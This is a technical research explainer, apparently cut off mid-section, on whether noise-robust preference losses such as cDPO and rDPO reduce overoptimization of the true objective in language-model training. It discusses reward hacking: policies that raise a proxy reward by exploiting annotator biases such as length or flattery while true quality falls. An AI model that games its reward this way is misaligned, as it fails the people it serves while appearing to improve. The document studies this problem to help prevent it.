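# Whether robustness to noisy preference labels reduces overoptimization of the true objective

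## Preference learning and the overoptimization of a learned reward

Developers train language models partly on comparisons. An annotator, who may be a person or another model, reads two responses to one prompt and marks the better one. The two responses and the mark form a preference pair. A training algorithm uses many thousands of these pairs to derive a numerical score for responses, called the proxy reward, and then makes high-scoring responses more probable. The proxy reward stands in for the true objective, the quality the designers want, which nobody can compute directly. Under enough optimization, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true objective stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimization. Overoptimization is a form of reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes as a shift of probability towards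 outputs that maximize the proxy and degrade the true objective.

Some preference labels are wrong, and several training losses are designed to limit the damage from randomly flipped labels. Saying that such a noise-robust loss reduces overoptimization could mean two things. The loss may recover quality lost to bad labels, so that the model performs better at its peak, or it may stop quality from falling as optimization continues. A loss can do either without the other, and a higher score at the end of training could result from either.

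### From preference pairs to a trained policy

Most of the losses at issue rest on a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has some reward $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model then fixes the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

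The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. At a lead of one point, 27% of labels therefore favour the response with the lower reward even if no labeller makes a mistake, so "wrong label" needs a careful definition. The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves every probability unchanged. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that pairs can identify only relative rewards.

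Developers fit a reward model by looking for the function $r$ that makes the recorded labels most probable. To do this, they minimize the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred response in a pair and $y_l$ is the rejected one.

The next step in the classical pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is to train the policy, which is the language model regarded as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses. The training objective is

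$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model before preference training. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses that the trained policy $\pi$ produces. It is zero when training has changed nothing and grows as the policy moves away from the reference, so we can use it to measure optimization pressure. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

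This problem has an exact solution. Collecting terms turns the objective into a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution, and a KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore that distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

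where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. In words, the optimum is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$. The exponential matters a good deal for what follows. Take two responses that the reference policy finds equally likely and whose rewards differ by one point. At $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy prefers the better one by a factor of 2.7, and at $\beta = 0.1$ by a factor of about 22,000. Errors in the reward go through the same exponential. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response that the proxy overrates by half a point ends up with nearly 150 times the weight it should have relative to the others.

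Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the formula above for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The term with $Z(x)$ is expensive to estimate, since it sums over all possible responses. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only their difference, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

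$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The implicit reward is the scaled log-ratio $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. A policy trained with DPO thus still has a proxy reward, which can be computed from its probabilities and those of the reference policy. The margin is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and it is the quantity inside the sigmoid.

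The gradient of this loss raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with each pair weighted by the sigmoid of minus its margin. A pair that the policy currently ranks against its label, with a margin of −2, gets a weight of 0.88, while a pair that it ranks in line with its label, with a margin of +2, gets 0.12. The largest weights therefore go to pairs whose label contradicts the current ranking. Once a policy ranks most pairs correctly, many of these pairs are likely to be mislabelled.

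### The gold-reward experiment

Plotting overoptimization requires a measure of the true objective, but human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of dozens of training runs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of human judges. It was the 6-billion-parameter reward model behind InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, and they treated its score, called the gold reward, as the true objective.

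The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels and held back the rest for validation. They then optimized a policy, usually of 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy, using reinforcement learning in some runs and best-of-$n$ sampling in others. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without further training the policy. They plotted the proxy score and the gold score against KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-$n$, this divergence has an exact formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so 1,000 draws correspond to about 5.9 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of KL.

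As optimization increases, the proxy score keeps rising, while the gold score peaks and then falls. One sample prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten responses, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of a hundred, it was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Single prompts are erratic (out of 30,000 responses, the top response was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55), and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many prompts.

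Gao and colleagues found formulas that fit these averages. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and with the gold score set to zero at the start, they are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constant $a$ governs the early gain and $b$ the reversal. They are $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the paper, but that $\beta$ is unrelated to the one above, which sets the penalty for drift. The best-of-$n$ formula came from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then correctly predicted a run up to $n = 60{,}000$, which is stronger evidence than a fit after the fact. Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$. More preference data raised gold scores and reduced their decline, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs barely beat chance. A KL penalty in reinforcement learning, the usual safeguard, did not improve the gold score reached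 at a given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping early. According to the paper, this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

The gold model always preferred the response with the higher gold score, rather than choosing at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. None of the 100,000 labels was therefore wrong by the gold reward, yet the gold score still fell. This shows that overoptimization can occur without the label noise that noise-robust losses are meant to handle, although such noise may well make it worse. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, for which high proxy scores no longer go with high gold scores. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since repeated the method with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, using both noiseless and noisy labels.

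A limitation of the design is that the gold model is right by definition. If human annotators are biased toward long or flattering answers, that bias is part of the gap between labels and what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main thing their experiment leaves out.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

DPO never queries a separate reward model on fresh responses, so it was not obvious that it would show the same pattern. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models (a family of open research models) with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on an existing dataset of 92,000 human comparisons, using seven values of $\beta$ and three losses. Besides DPO, the losses were IPO, which penalizes the squared distance of the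 margin from a fixed target, and SLiC, whose penalty drops to zero once the margin is large enough. Instead of a gold score, they plotted win rate against KL divergence. The win rate was the share of 256 held-out prompts on which GPT-4 judged the model's summary better than the one in the dataset.

The win-rate curves were again hump-shaped. Runs with a small $\beta$, which constrains the policy less, did best after about a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the exact shape of the curve is still uncertain.

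These experiments also found that the implicit reward's accuracy at predicting which response annotators preferred was almost unrelated to win rate among models of the same size. A better fit to preference labels, even clean ones, is therefore not enough to show that a noise-robust loss produces a better policy. Rafailov and colleagues argue that this happens because the loss constrains only differences between responses in the dataset, and many different policies satisfy those constraints equally well, including some that put much of their probability on responses that appear in no pair.

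The win rate is weaker evidence about the true objective than a gold score. GPT-4 did not label the pairs, so a drop may reflect disagreement between GPT-4 and the annotators as well as overoptimization. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% also has a standard error of about three percentage points, which makes small differences between neighbouring runs hard to interpret. The experiment shows that directly trained policies decline too, but because an unknown share of the human labels are wrong, it cannot show how much of the decline is due to those errors.

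### Peak, divergence at the peak, and fall

Three measurements describe such a curve well enough to compare training losses. The peak true reward is the highest gold score (or win rate) along the run. The KL divergence at the peak measures how far the policy can be optimized against the proxy before further optimization does harm. The fall is the true reward lost between the peak and a stated later point. Rafailov and colleagues count a plateau, where the fall is zero, as overoptimization, whereas Aouad and colleagues use the word only for a decrease.

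Claims about robustness often run the peak and the fall together, and the best-of-$n$ formula shows how far they can separate. The curve $d(a - bd)$ peaks at $d = a/2b$, where its height is $a^2/4b$. (A figure caption in the paper by Gao and colleagues gives $a/2b$ as the maximum score, but on their own formula that is its location.) Going a further distance $s$ past the peak costs exactly $b s^2$. The constant $a$ does not appear in that cost, so a method that improves $a$ alone raises the peak and leaves the descent beyond it just as steep. With invented values:

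| | $a$ | $b$ | Peak true reward | KL at the peak | Fall over the next 2 units of $d$ | True reward at KL 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 1.00 | −1.25 |
| Higher peak, same fall | 1.2 | 0.25 | 1.44 | 5.8 | 1.00 | −0.25 |
| Same peak, smaller fall | 0.8 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 6.3 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

A developer who could stop each run at its peak would choose the method in the middle row, which is 44% better than the ordinary loss. But it overoptimizes as badly as the ordinary loss, and by a KL divergence of 25 its score has fallen below the reference policy's score of zero. The method in the bottom row peaks no higher, but it is the best choice beyond a KL divergence of about 20. In practice, developers have no gold score to show where the peak was, and they may well train past it.

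The choice of end point can also make a method look better than it is. At a fixed KL divergence of 16, the true reward has fallen by 1.00 from its peak under the ordinary loss and by only 0.64 under the method in the middle row. The reward falls at least as steeply under that method, but it starts falling later, so less of the fall happens before the cut-off. A report of the fall at a fixed divergence should therefore also give the divergence at the peak. Those divergences are comparable only between runs that use the same kind of optimization, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-$n$ sampling, both on the way to the peak and on the way down.

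## Three kinds of error in preference data

In the gold-reward experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the policy overoptimized even though every label was correct. Real preference data also contain wrong labels, and some kinds damage a learned reward far more than others. To distinguish them, let $\Delta$ be the true reward of response $y_1$ minus that of response $y_2$, and call $p = \sigma(\Delta)$ the clean probability. This is the share of labels that would favor $y_1$ if annotators followed the Bradley-Terry model for the true reward. Label error is a gap between $p$ and $\tilde p$, the probability that the recorded label favors $y_1$.

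### Symmetric label noise

Suppose that something reverses each recorded label with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the two responses contain. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adopt this model with a flip rate below one half. A recorded label can favour $y_1$ in two ways: the annotator preferred $y_1$ and no flip occurred, or the annotator preferred $y_2$ and a flip did occur. Adding the two gives

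$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

At a flip rate of 20%, a clean preference of 90% becomes 74%, one of 60% becomes 56%, and an even split stays even. The multiplier $1-2\varepsilon$ is positive for any flip rate below one half, so the response that would win most of the clean labels still wins most of the noisy ones, but by a smaller margin. No response can win more than $1-\varepsilon$ of the labels, so at a 20% flip rate the apparent lead cannot exceed $\log 4$, about 1.4 points, however much better one response is.

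Weaker preferences also take more labels to detect. A flip rate of $\varepsilon$ multiplies the preference probability's distance from one half by $1-2\varepsilon$, so finding which response in a pair is preferred more often takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels. At a flip rate of 40%, that is 25 times as many.

### Systematic error

Now suppose that annotators lean towards responses with some property that the true objective does not reward. Let $f(y)$ measure the property, for example length in hundreds of words or agreement with the user's stated opinion, and let $b$ be the strength of the lean. The error then enters inside the sigmoid, as an addition to the reward difference:

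$$\tilde p = \sigma\big(\Delta + b\,[f(y_1) - f(y_2)]\big).$$

The ordering reverses whenever the added term has the opposite sign to $\Delta$ and a larger magnitude. For example, if the bias adds 0.3 points per hundred words, and $y_1$ is half a point better than $y_2$ but 300 words shorter, the difference inside the sigmoid falls from $0.5$ to $0.5 - 0.9 = -0.4$. The share of labels that $y_1$ wins then falls from 62% to 40%.

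The terms regroup into the difference between $r(y_1) + b f(y_1)$ and $r(y_2) + b f(y_2)$, so biased annotators produce exactly the labels that unbiased ones would produce if the true reward were $r + bf$. A reward model can fit these labels perfectly, and the fit will not reveal the bias. Symmetric noise can be detected, at least in principle, because the leads inferred from the labels no longer add up. At a 20% flip rate, a true lead of two points appears as 0.99, but two such leads in a row, four points in all, appear as 1.32.

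The policy then amplifies the bias through the exponential in the optimal-policy formula. At $\beta = 0.1$, each extra hundred words multiplies a response's weight by $e^{0.3/0.1}$, about 20. If users benefit from longer answers, that part of length's effect on labels is not an error and belongs in $r$, and only the excess belongs in $bf$.

### Coverage gaps

A coverage gap is a region of possible responses that the preference pairs leave out, or almost leave out, so its labels are missing rather than wrong. Theoretical guarantees often assume there are no such gaps. For example, *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that every possible pair has some chance of appearing in the data. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues note that, in practice, the pairs come from the model before preference training, and pairs from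 the policy that training is supposed to find are hard to obtain.

Suppose a dataset compares prose answers with other prose answers and tables with other tables, but never prose with a table. Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding 10 points to the reward of every table would leave the predicted probability of every label unchanged, so the labels don't determine how tables should score relative to prose. A trained reward model still scores tables against prose by extrapolating from what it has learned elsewhere, and if it scores tables too high, the policy will produce tables.

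### A test that separates them

These errors differ in whether more data from the same annotators and the same source of responses would remove them, and in whether they let a policy raise its proxy reward by producing some feature without improving quality.

| | Would more data of the same kind remove it? | Can a policy gain by producing a feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric label noise | Yes, as regards which response is better; leads stay too small unless the loss corrects for the flips | No, apart from chance patterns that fade as the data grow |
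| Systematic error | No; the learned reward settles on $r + bf$ | Yes, by producing $f$ |
| Coverage gap | No, if the source never produces the missing responses; slowly, if it rarely does | Perhaps, but the labels do not show which feature |

To answer the first question, a developer can train reward models on larger and larger samples and score them on a set of trusted comparisons. To answer the second, the developer can edit responses to add the feature while keeping their quality fixed. An error that persists as the sample grows could be a bias or a gap. Asking the same annotators about the missing kinds of response would show which it is, because their answers would fill a gap but not remove a bias.

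Theory supports the answer for random flips, even under ordinary losses. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, model prompts as points in two clusters, each with its own correct response, and flip labels at rate $\varepsilon$. If the clusters are far enough apart and $\varepsilon$ is below one half by a margin of order $\sqrt{\log N / N}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples, the trained model misranks almost no new pairs. The tolerable flip rate approaches 50% as the dataset grows. The theorem covers a limited number of training steps. It also assumes that new pairs come from the same clusters as the training data, so it does not apply to coverage gaps.

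Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a related bound for their corrected loss, which requires a known flip rate and good coverage. The error is at most of order $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$, for $d$ policy parameters and $n$ pairs. At a 40% flip rate, the bound is five times its value with clean labels. Offsetting this takes 25 times as many pairs, the same factor as in the calculation for a single pair.

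### Close calls

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, count a label as noise whenever it contradicts the gold reward. Annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly are noisy under that definition, since they sometimes pick the worse response. They have zero error under the definition used here, because $\tilde p = p$. Their inconsistency is useful because a reward model learns from it that two responses have similar rewards.

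Im and Li distinguish the two situations. In their $\varepsilon$-mislabeled data, all labels start out correct and some are flipped at random, so every pair shows the same split of $1-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, however close the two responses are. In their $\omega$-uncertain data, annotators choose $y_1$ with probability $\sigma(\Delta/\omega)$, where $\Delta$ is the lead of $y_1$ in true reward, so a larger $\omega$ brings each judgement nearer to a coin toss. Dividing every lead by $\omega$ keeps the leads in proportion. The optimal policy is therefore the one the true reward would give with a penalty of $\beta\omega$ instead of $\beta$, and a developer could undo the effect by lowering $\beta$. No change of $\beta$ undoes flips, because they compress large leads more than small ones. For a response that is six points better, $\omega = 2$ leaves a preference of 95%, while a 20% flip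 rate leaves 80%.

### Flips that depend on the pair

Annotators probably make more mistakes on long or difficult pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates a separate flip rate for each pair, using features such as the average length of the two responses and the absolute difference in length. These features do not depend on the order of the responses, so the model can make flips more likely when the lengths differ greatly, but it cannot make them favour the longer response. Flips change which response is more likely to be labelled as preferred only if the pair's flip rate exceeds one half.

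Label flips always put $\tilde p$ between $p$ and $1-p$, even if the flip rate varies, but a length bias can push it outside that range. If the better response in the earlier example were also the one with 300 extra words, its share of the labels would rise from 62% to 80%, which would require a negative flip rate.

Flips that favour neither side can still distort the reward model if they are more common for some properties than others. Suppose that accuracy and detail count equally in the true reward, that each training pair differs by one point in just one of them, and that annotators flip 40% of the labels on detail and none on accuracy. A reward model that adds up the two properties will give a point of accuracy a weight of 1 and a point of detail a weight of about 0.19. If one response then has one more point of detail than another but half a point less accuracy, the model will rank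 it lower even though it is better. This happens even though most labels on every training pair were right, and more labels of the same kind would not help. A policy could then increase its learned reward by giving up too much detail for a little accuracy. So it seems best to treat flips that favour neither side as random noise only when their rate is roughly even across the properties that matter.

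### Flips that depend on position

Some annotators favour whichever response comes first on the screen. Nishimori and colleagues allow for this with two flip rates, $\varepsilon_p$ when the clean label favours the first response and $\varepsilon_n$ when it favours the second, and they prove a lemma that reduces the two to one. When the responses trade places, the reward difference changes sign, and so does the label, so the loss on the pair stays the same. We can therefore shuffle the order within every pair without changing the training problem. After the shuffle, each position wins half of the clean labels, and the flip rate is the average

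$$\varepsilon = \pi\,\varepsilon_p + (1-\pi)\,\varepsilon_n,$$

where $\pi$ is the share of clean labels that favoured the first response before the shuffle. In the paper's example, $\pi = 0.8$, $\varepsilon_p = 0$ and $\varepsilon_n = 0.5$, which gives a symmetric flip rate of 10%.

The reduction works for position because position is not part of a response, so shuffling can separate the error from the text. Length, however, is part of the response. If annotators always choose the longer response, their error rate after a shuffle is the same whichever position holds the better one. The errors look symmetric by the lemma's measure, but they all favour the longer response. For the noise to be truly symmetric, the original order must also be unrelated to content, which the noise model assumes only implicitly.

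Nishimori and colleagues illustrate asymmetric noise with an annotator who prefers GPT-4's responses to those of the older GPT-3.5 regardless of quality. This bias concerns content, and it appears as a position effect only if GPT-4's responses always come first. The annotator's flip rate is 1 on pairs where GPT-3.5 did better and 0 on the rest, whereas the lemma assumes a rate below one half. If GPT-3.5 did better on a fifth of the pairs, the average flip rate is 20%, which looks harmless even though every label in that fifth is reversed. The paper lists as a limitation its assumption that noise is unrelated to the particular pair.

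### Annotators who want different things

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer concise answers and 30% prefer detailed ones equally strongly. If each annotator in the majority chooses the concise answer with probability $p$, a pooled label favours it with probability $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$, which is also the formula for symmetric noise with a flip rate of 30%. However many pooled labels we collect, we can't tell from them whether 30% of annotators sincerely prefer detailed answers or 30% of labels were flipped through carelessness.

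When annotators' tastes differ, whether the minority's labels count as error depends on the true objective. If the designers want to serve the majority taste, the minority's labels behave like random flips. If they want to serve both groups, a loss that treats disagreement as noise discards information they need. If people who like concise answers are 70% of annotators but 40% of users, the labels have a systematic error relative to what users want, and collecting more labels from the same pool will not remove it.

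Disagreements over taste appear to be common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined samples of disputed pairs from two datasets with several annotators per pair. Differences over how long an answer should be played a part in 38% of the sampled disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while factual errors and other defects in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste and not from annotators' mistakes. Standard reward models gave disputed pairs gaps in reward similar to those of pairs on which annotators agreed, even after training on every individual label.

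### A condition that raters share

Working conditions could also shift preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained strain start to favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation. If strained raters supply 20% of the labels, and strain raises their preference for such a response by 15 percentage points, the pooled preference moves by three percentage points, for example from 0.50 to 0.53. Flips, by contrast, leave a 50/50 split unchanged at any rate. The fitted reward gives the validating response a lead of $\log(0.53/0.47)$, or about 0.12 points, and the optimal policy multiplies that response's odds by $e^{0.12/\beta}$, which is a factor of 3.3 at $\beta = 0.1$.

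If raters' moods varied independently and in no particular direction, their effects would average out like random noise. A shift in one direction survives averaging, even if raters don't influence each other. Correlation between raters causes a separate problem by making the shift harder to measure. With clusters of 200 raters and a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, 1,000 raters provide only about as much precision as 48 independent ones.

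This would be a systematic error under the two-question test, but it is still a hypothesis. The numbers are illustrative. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, with little direct evidence from preference ranking.

### Disagreement rates

Published rates of disagreement are high and depend heavily on what the researchers measured. Gao, Alon and Metzler collected rates of disagreement with reference labels, while Zhang and colleagues counted pairs on which annotators disagreed with each other. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels as probably wrong.

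| Measure | Data | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels against reference labels | MT-Bench | 19–37% | Gao, Alon and Metzler |
| AI judges against reference labels | MT-Bench | 15–34% | Gao, Alon and Metzler |
| Annotators against one another | MultiPref | 39% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Annotators against one another | HelpSteer2 | 24% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Labels that Cleanlab flagged | PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.4% | Pan and colleagues |
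| Labels that Cleanlab flagged | UltraFeedback | 6.1% | Pan and colleagues |
| Labels that Cleanlab flagged | HH-RLHF | 39% | Pan and colleagues |
| Labels that Cleanlab flagged | SHP | 48% | Pan and colleagues |

The two highest Cleanlab figures may be too high. Pan and colleagues use scores for single responses, whereas HH-RLHF and SHP consist of comparisons. A response that won its comparison may well be worse than one that lost a different comparison, so some of the flagged labels may be correct. Im and Li cite estimates of more than 25% for HH-RLHF.

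Even an accurate error rate would not reveal the kind of error. Suppose the longer response is better in 70% of pairs and annotators always choose the longer one. Their labels are wrong 30% of the time, the same rate as if they had known the better response and 30% of their labels had then been flipped at random. The first set of labels trains a reward model to favor length, while in the second the better response is still more likely to be chosen in every pair. Agreement between annotators is an even worse guide. Two annotators who always choose the longer response agree every time, while two whose labels are flipped independently at a 30% rate agree only 58% of the time. A coverage gap affects neither the error rate nor the agreement rate.

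Annotation researchers have long known about this problem. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) showed that machine learning can tolerate low agreement between annotators as long as the disagreement looks random. When the disagreement has a pattern, the model learns it, and measured performance overstates true performance. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides annotation error into parts due to the item, the annotator and the occasion. It illustrates item error with an ambiguous claim on which two annotators make the same mistake.

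Asking the same annotators twice helps somewhat to distinguish kinds of error. *Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes interpreting agreement between annotators together with each annotator's consistency over time. Annotators who disagree with each other but keep their own answers suggest differing perspectives, while annotators who agree with each other but change their answers over time suggest systematic error. Strain that affects all the annotators at some times and not others could produce the second pattern. If all the annotators always preferred longer responses, however, they would agree both times, and the scheme would class their labels as good.

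The strongest evidence that the rate of wrong labels might be enough to predict the harm comes from an experiment by Gao, Alon and Metzler. They corrupted a gold reward model's labels with random flips, Bradley-Terry randomness, or normally distributed errors in each response's score. At equal rates of wrong labels, all three did similar harm to policies trained with DPO, and the researchers concluded that the harm depends on the rate of error rather than the type. But none of the three types favours a particular feature of the responses, so the conclusion does not extend to systematic error.

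## What noise-robust losses do to training

Researchers have proposed many training losses for preference data with wrong labels, and nearly all assume symmetric label noise. Most keep the structure of DPO and change how strongly each pair updates the policy at a given margin. These updates also move the policy away from the reference policy, so a loss that handles flipped labels differently will usually change how far the policy drifts.

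Write $m$ for the margin of a pair, and $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m) = \log(1+e^{-m})$ for DPO's loss on that pair. Reversing the label turns $m$ into $-m$, and a line of algebra gives

$$\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m.$$

A reversed label therefore changes a pair's loss by exactly its margin.

### Conservative DPO

According to the policy's implicit reward, a recorded label is right with probability $\sigma(m)$. If labels flip at rate $\varepsilon$, the probability of seeing that label is $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)$, and maximum likelihood would minimize minus the logarithm of this sum. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in a 2023 note, averages the two logarithms instead. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that the result is an upper bound on the maximum-likelihood loss:

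$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + \varepsilon m.$$

The first form is label smoothing, which treats each label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$. The equivalent second form adds a penalty of $\varepsilon$ times the margin to the unsmoothed loss.

Moving the logarithm changes what the policy learns. The maximum-likelihood loss is minimized at the clean probability because it accounts for the flips. cDPO smooths labels that the flips have already pulled toward 50%. At a 20% flip rate, a clean preference of 90% appears in the labels as 74%, and minimizing cDPO's loss brings the policy to 64%.

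### Robust DPO

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a loss whose average over random flips equals DPO's loss on the clean label. To find one, start from a mixture $a\,\ell(m) + b\,\ell(-m)$, and let $m_0$ be the margin of the pair under its clean label. The label survives with probability $1-\varepsilon$, which gives $m = m_0$, and flips with probability $\varepsilon$, which gives $m = -m_0$. The average loss is then

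$$\big[(1-\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon b\big]\,\ell(m_0) + \big[\varepsilon a + (1-\varepsilon)b\big]\,\ell(-m_0).$$

For this to equal $\ell(m_0)$, the first bracket must be one and the second zero. Solving the two equations gives $a = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$ and $b = -\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$, so the loss of robust DPO (rDPO) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

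So cDPO charges for margin, while rDPO pays for it. Suppose that a dataset contains many labels for one kind of pair, with a clean preference of 90%, a flip rate of 20% and $\beta = 0.1$. The three losses then have these optima:

| Loss | Learned preference | Margin | Factor by which the odds of the better response rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74% | 1.05 | 35,000 |
| cDPO | 64% | 0.59 | 375 |
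| rDPO | 90% | 2.20 | 3.5 billion |

The last row is also what DPO would learn from clean labels. But rDPO equals the clean loss only on average, and a single label can move it far from that average. The standard deviation over flips is $\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}{1-2\varepsilon}\,|m|$, which is 0.37 times the margin at a flip rate of 10% and 2.4 times at 40%. Because this scales with the margin, the correction gets noisier as the policy drifts. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues keep the variance finite by assuming a fixed limit on the policy's scores.

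### Gradient weights and drift

Each pair's weight in the gradient is minus the slope of its loss in $m$. With the second form of each loss, the weights are immediate:

$$w_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \sigma(-m), \qquad w_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = \sigma(-m) - \varepsilon, \qquad w_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \sigma(-m) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

At a flip rate of 10%, they come to:

| Margin | −4 | −2 | 0 | +2 | +4 |
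|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| cDPO | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| rDPO | 1.11 | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

cDPO stops pushing on a pair when the preference probability $\sigma(m)$ reaches $1-\varepsilon$, and beyond that point it pulls the margin back. At a flip rate of 10% the stopping point is $m = \log 9 = 2.2$, which at $\beta = 0.1$ is a log-ratio margin of about 22. That is hardly a tight leash, since the relative odds of the two responses have by then changed by a factor of $9^{10}$, or 3.5 billion. With an assumed flip rate of 40%, the log-ratio margin stops at 4 and the factor is 58.

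rDPO never stops pushing a pair's margin up, because its weight never falls below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 0.125 at a flip rate of 10% and 2 at 40%. At a flip rate of 40%, the weight stays between 2 and 3 whatever the margin, so rDPO pushes on every pair almost equally. Much of its robustness comes from this more even weighting, since DPO puts its largest weights on pairs that may well be mislabelled. DPO's weights at margins of −2 and +2 differ by a factor of more than seven. At a flip rate of 10%, rDPO cuts that factor to about four, while cDPO raises it to about forty.

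How much extra drift the floor causes depends on whether pairs with opposite labels push against each other. Suppose first that many pairs share a pattern, the clean label always favours the same side, and the policy must give all of them the same margin $m$ towards that side. Correct labels push $m$ up and flipped labels push it down. The net push is $\sigma(-m)$ for rDPO, the same as for DPO on clean labels, but $\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$ for DPO on the noisy labels. Flipped labels therefore slow the growth of $m$ under plain DPO, and rDPO removes this effect.

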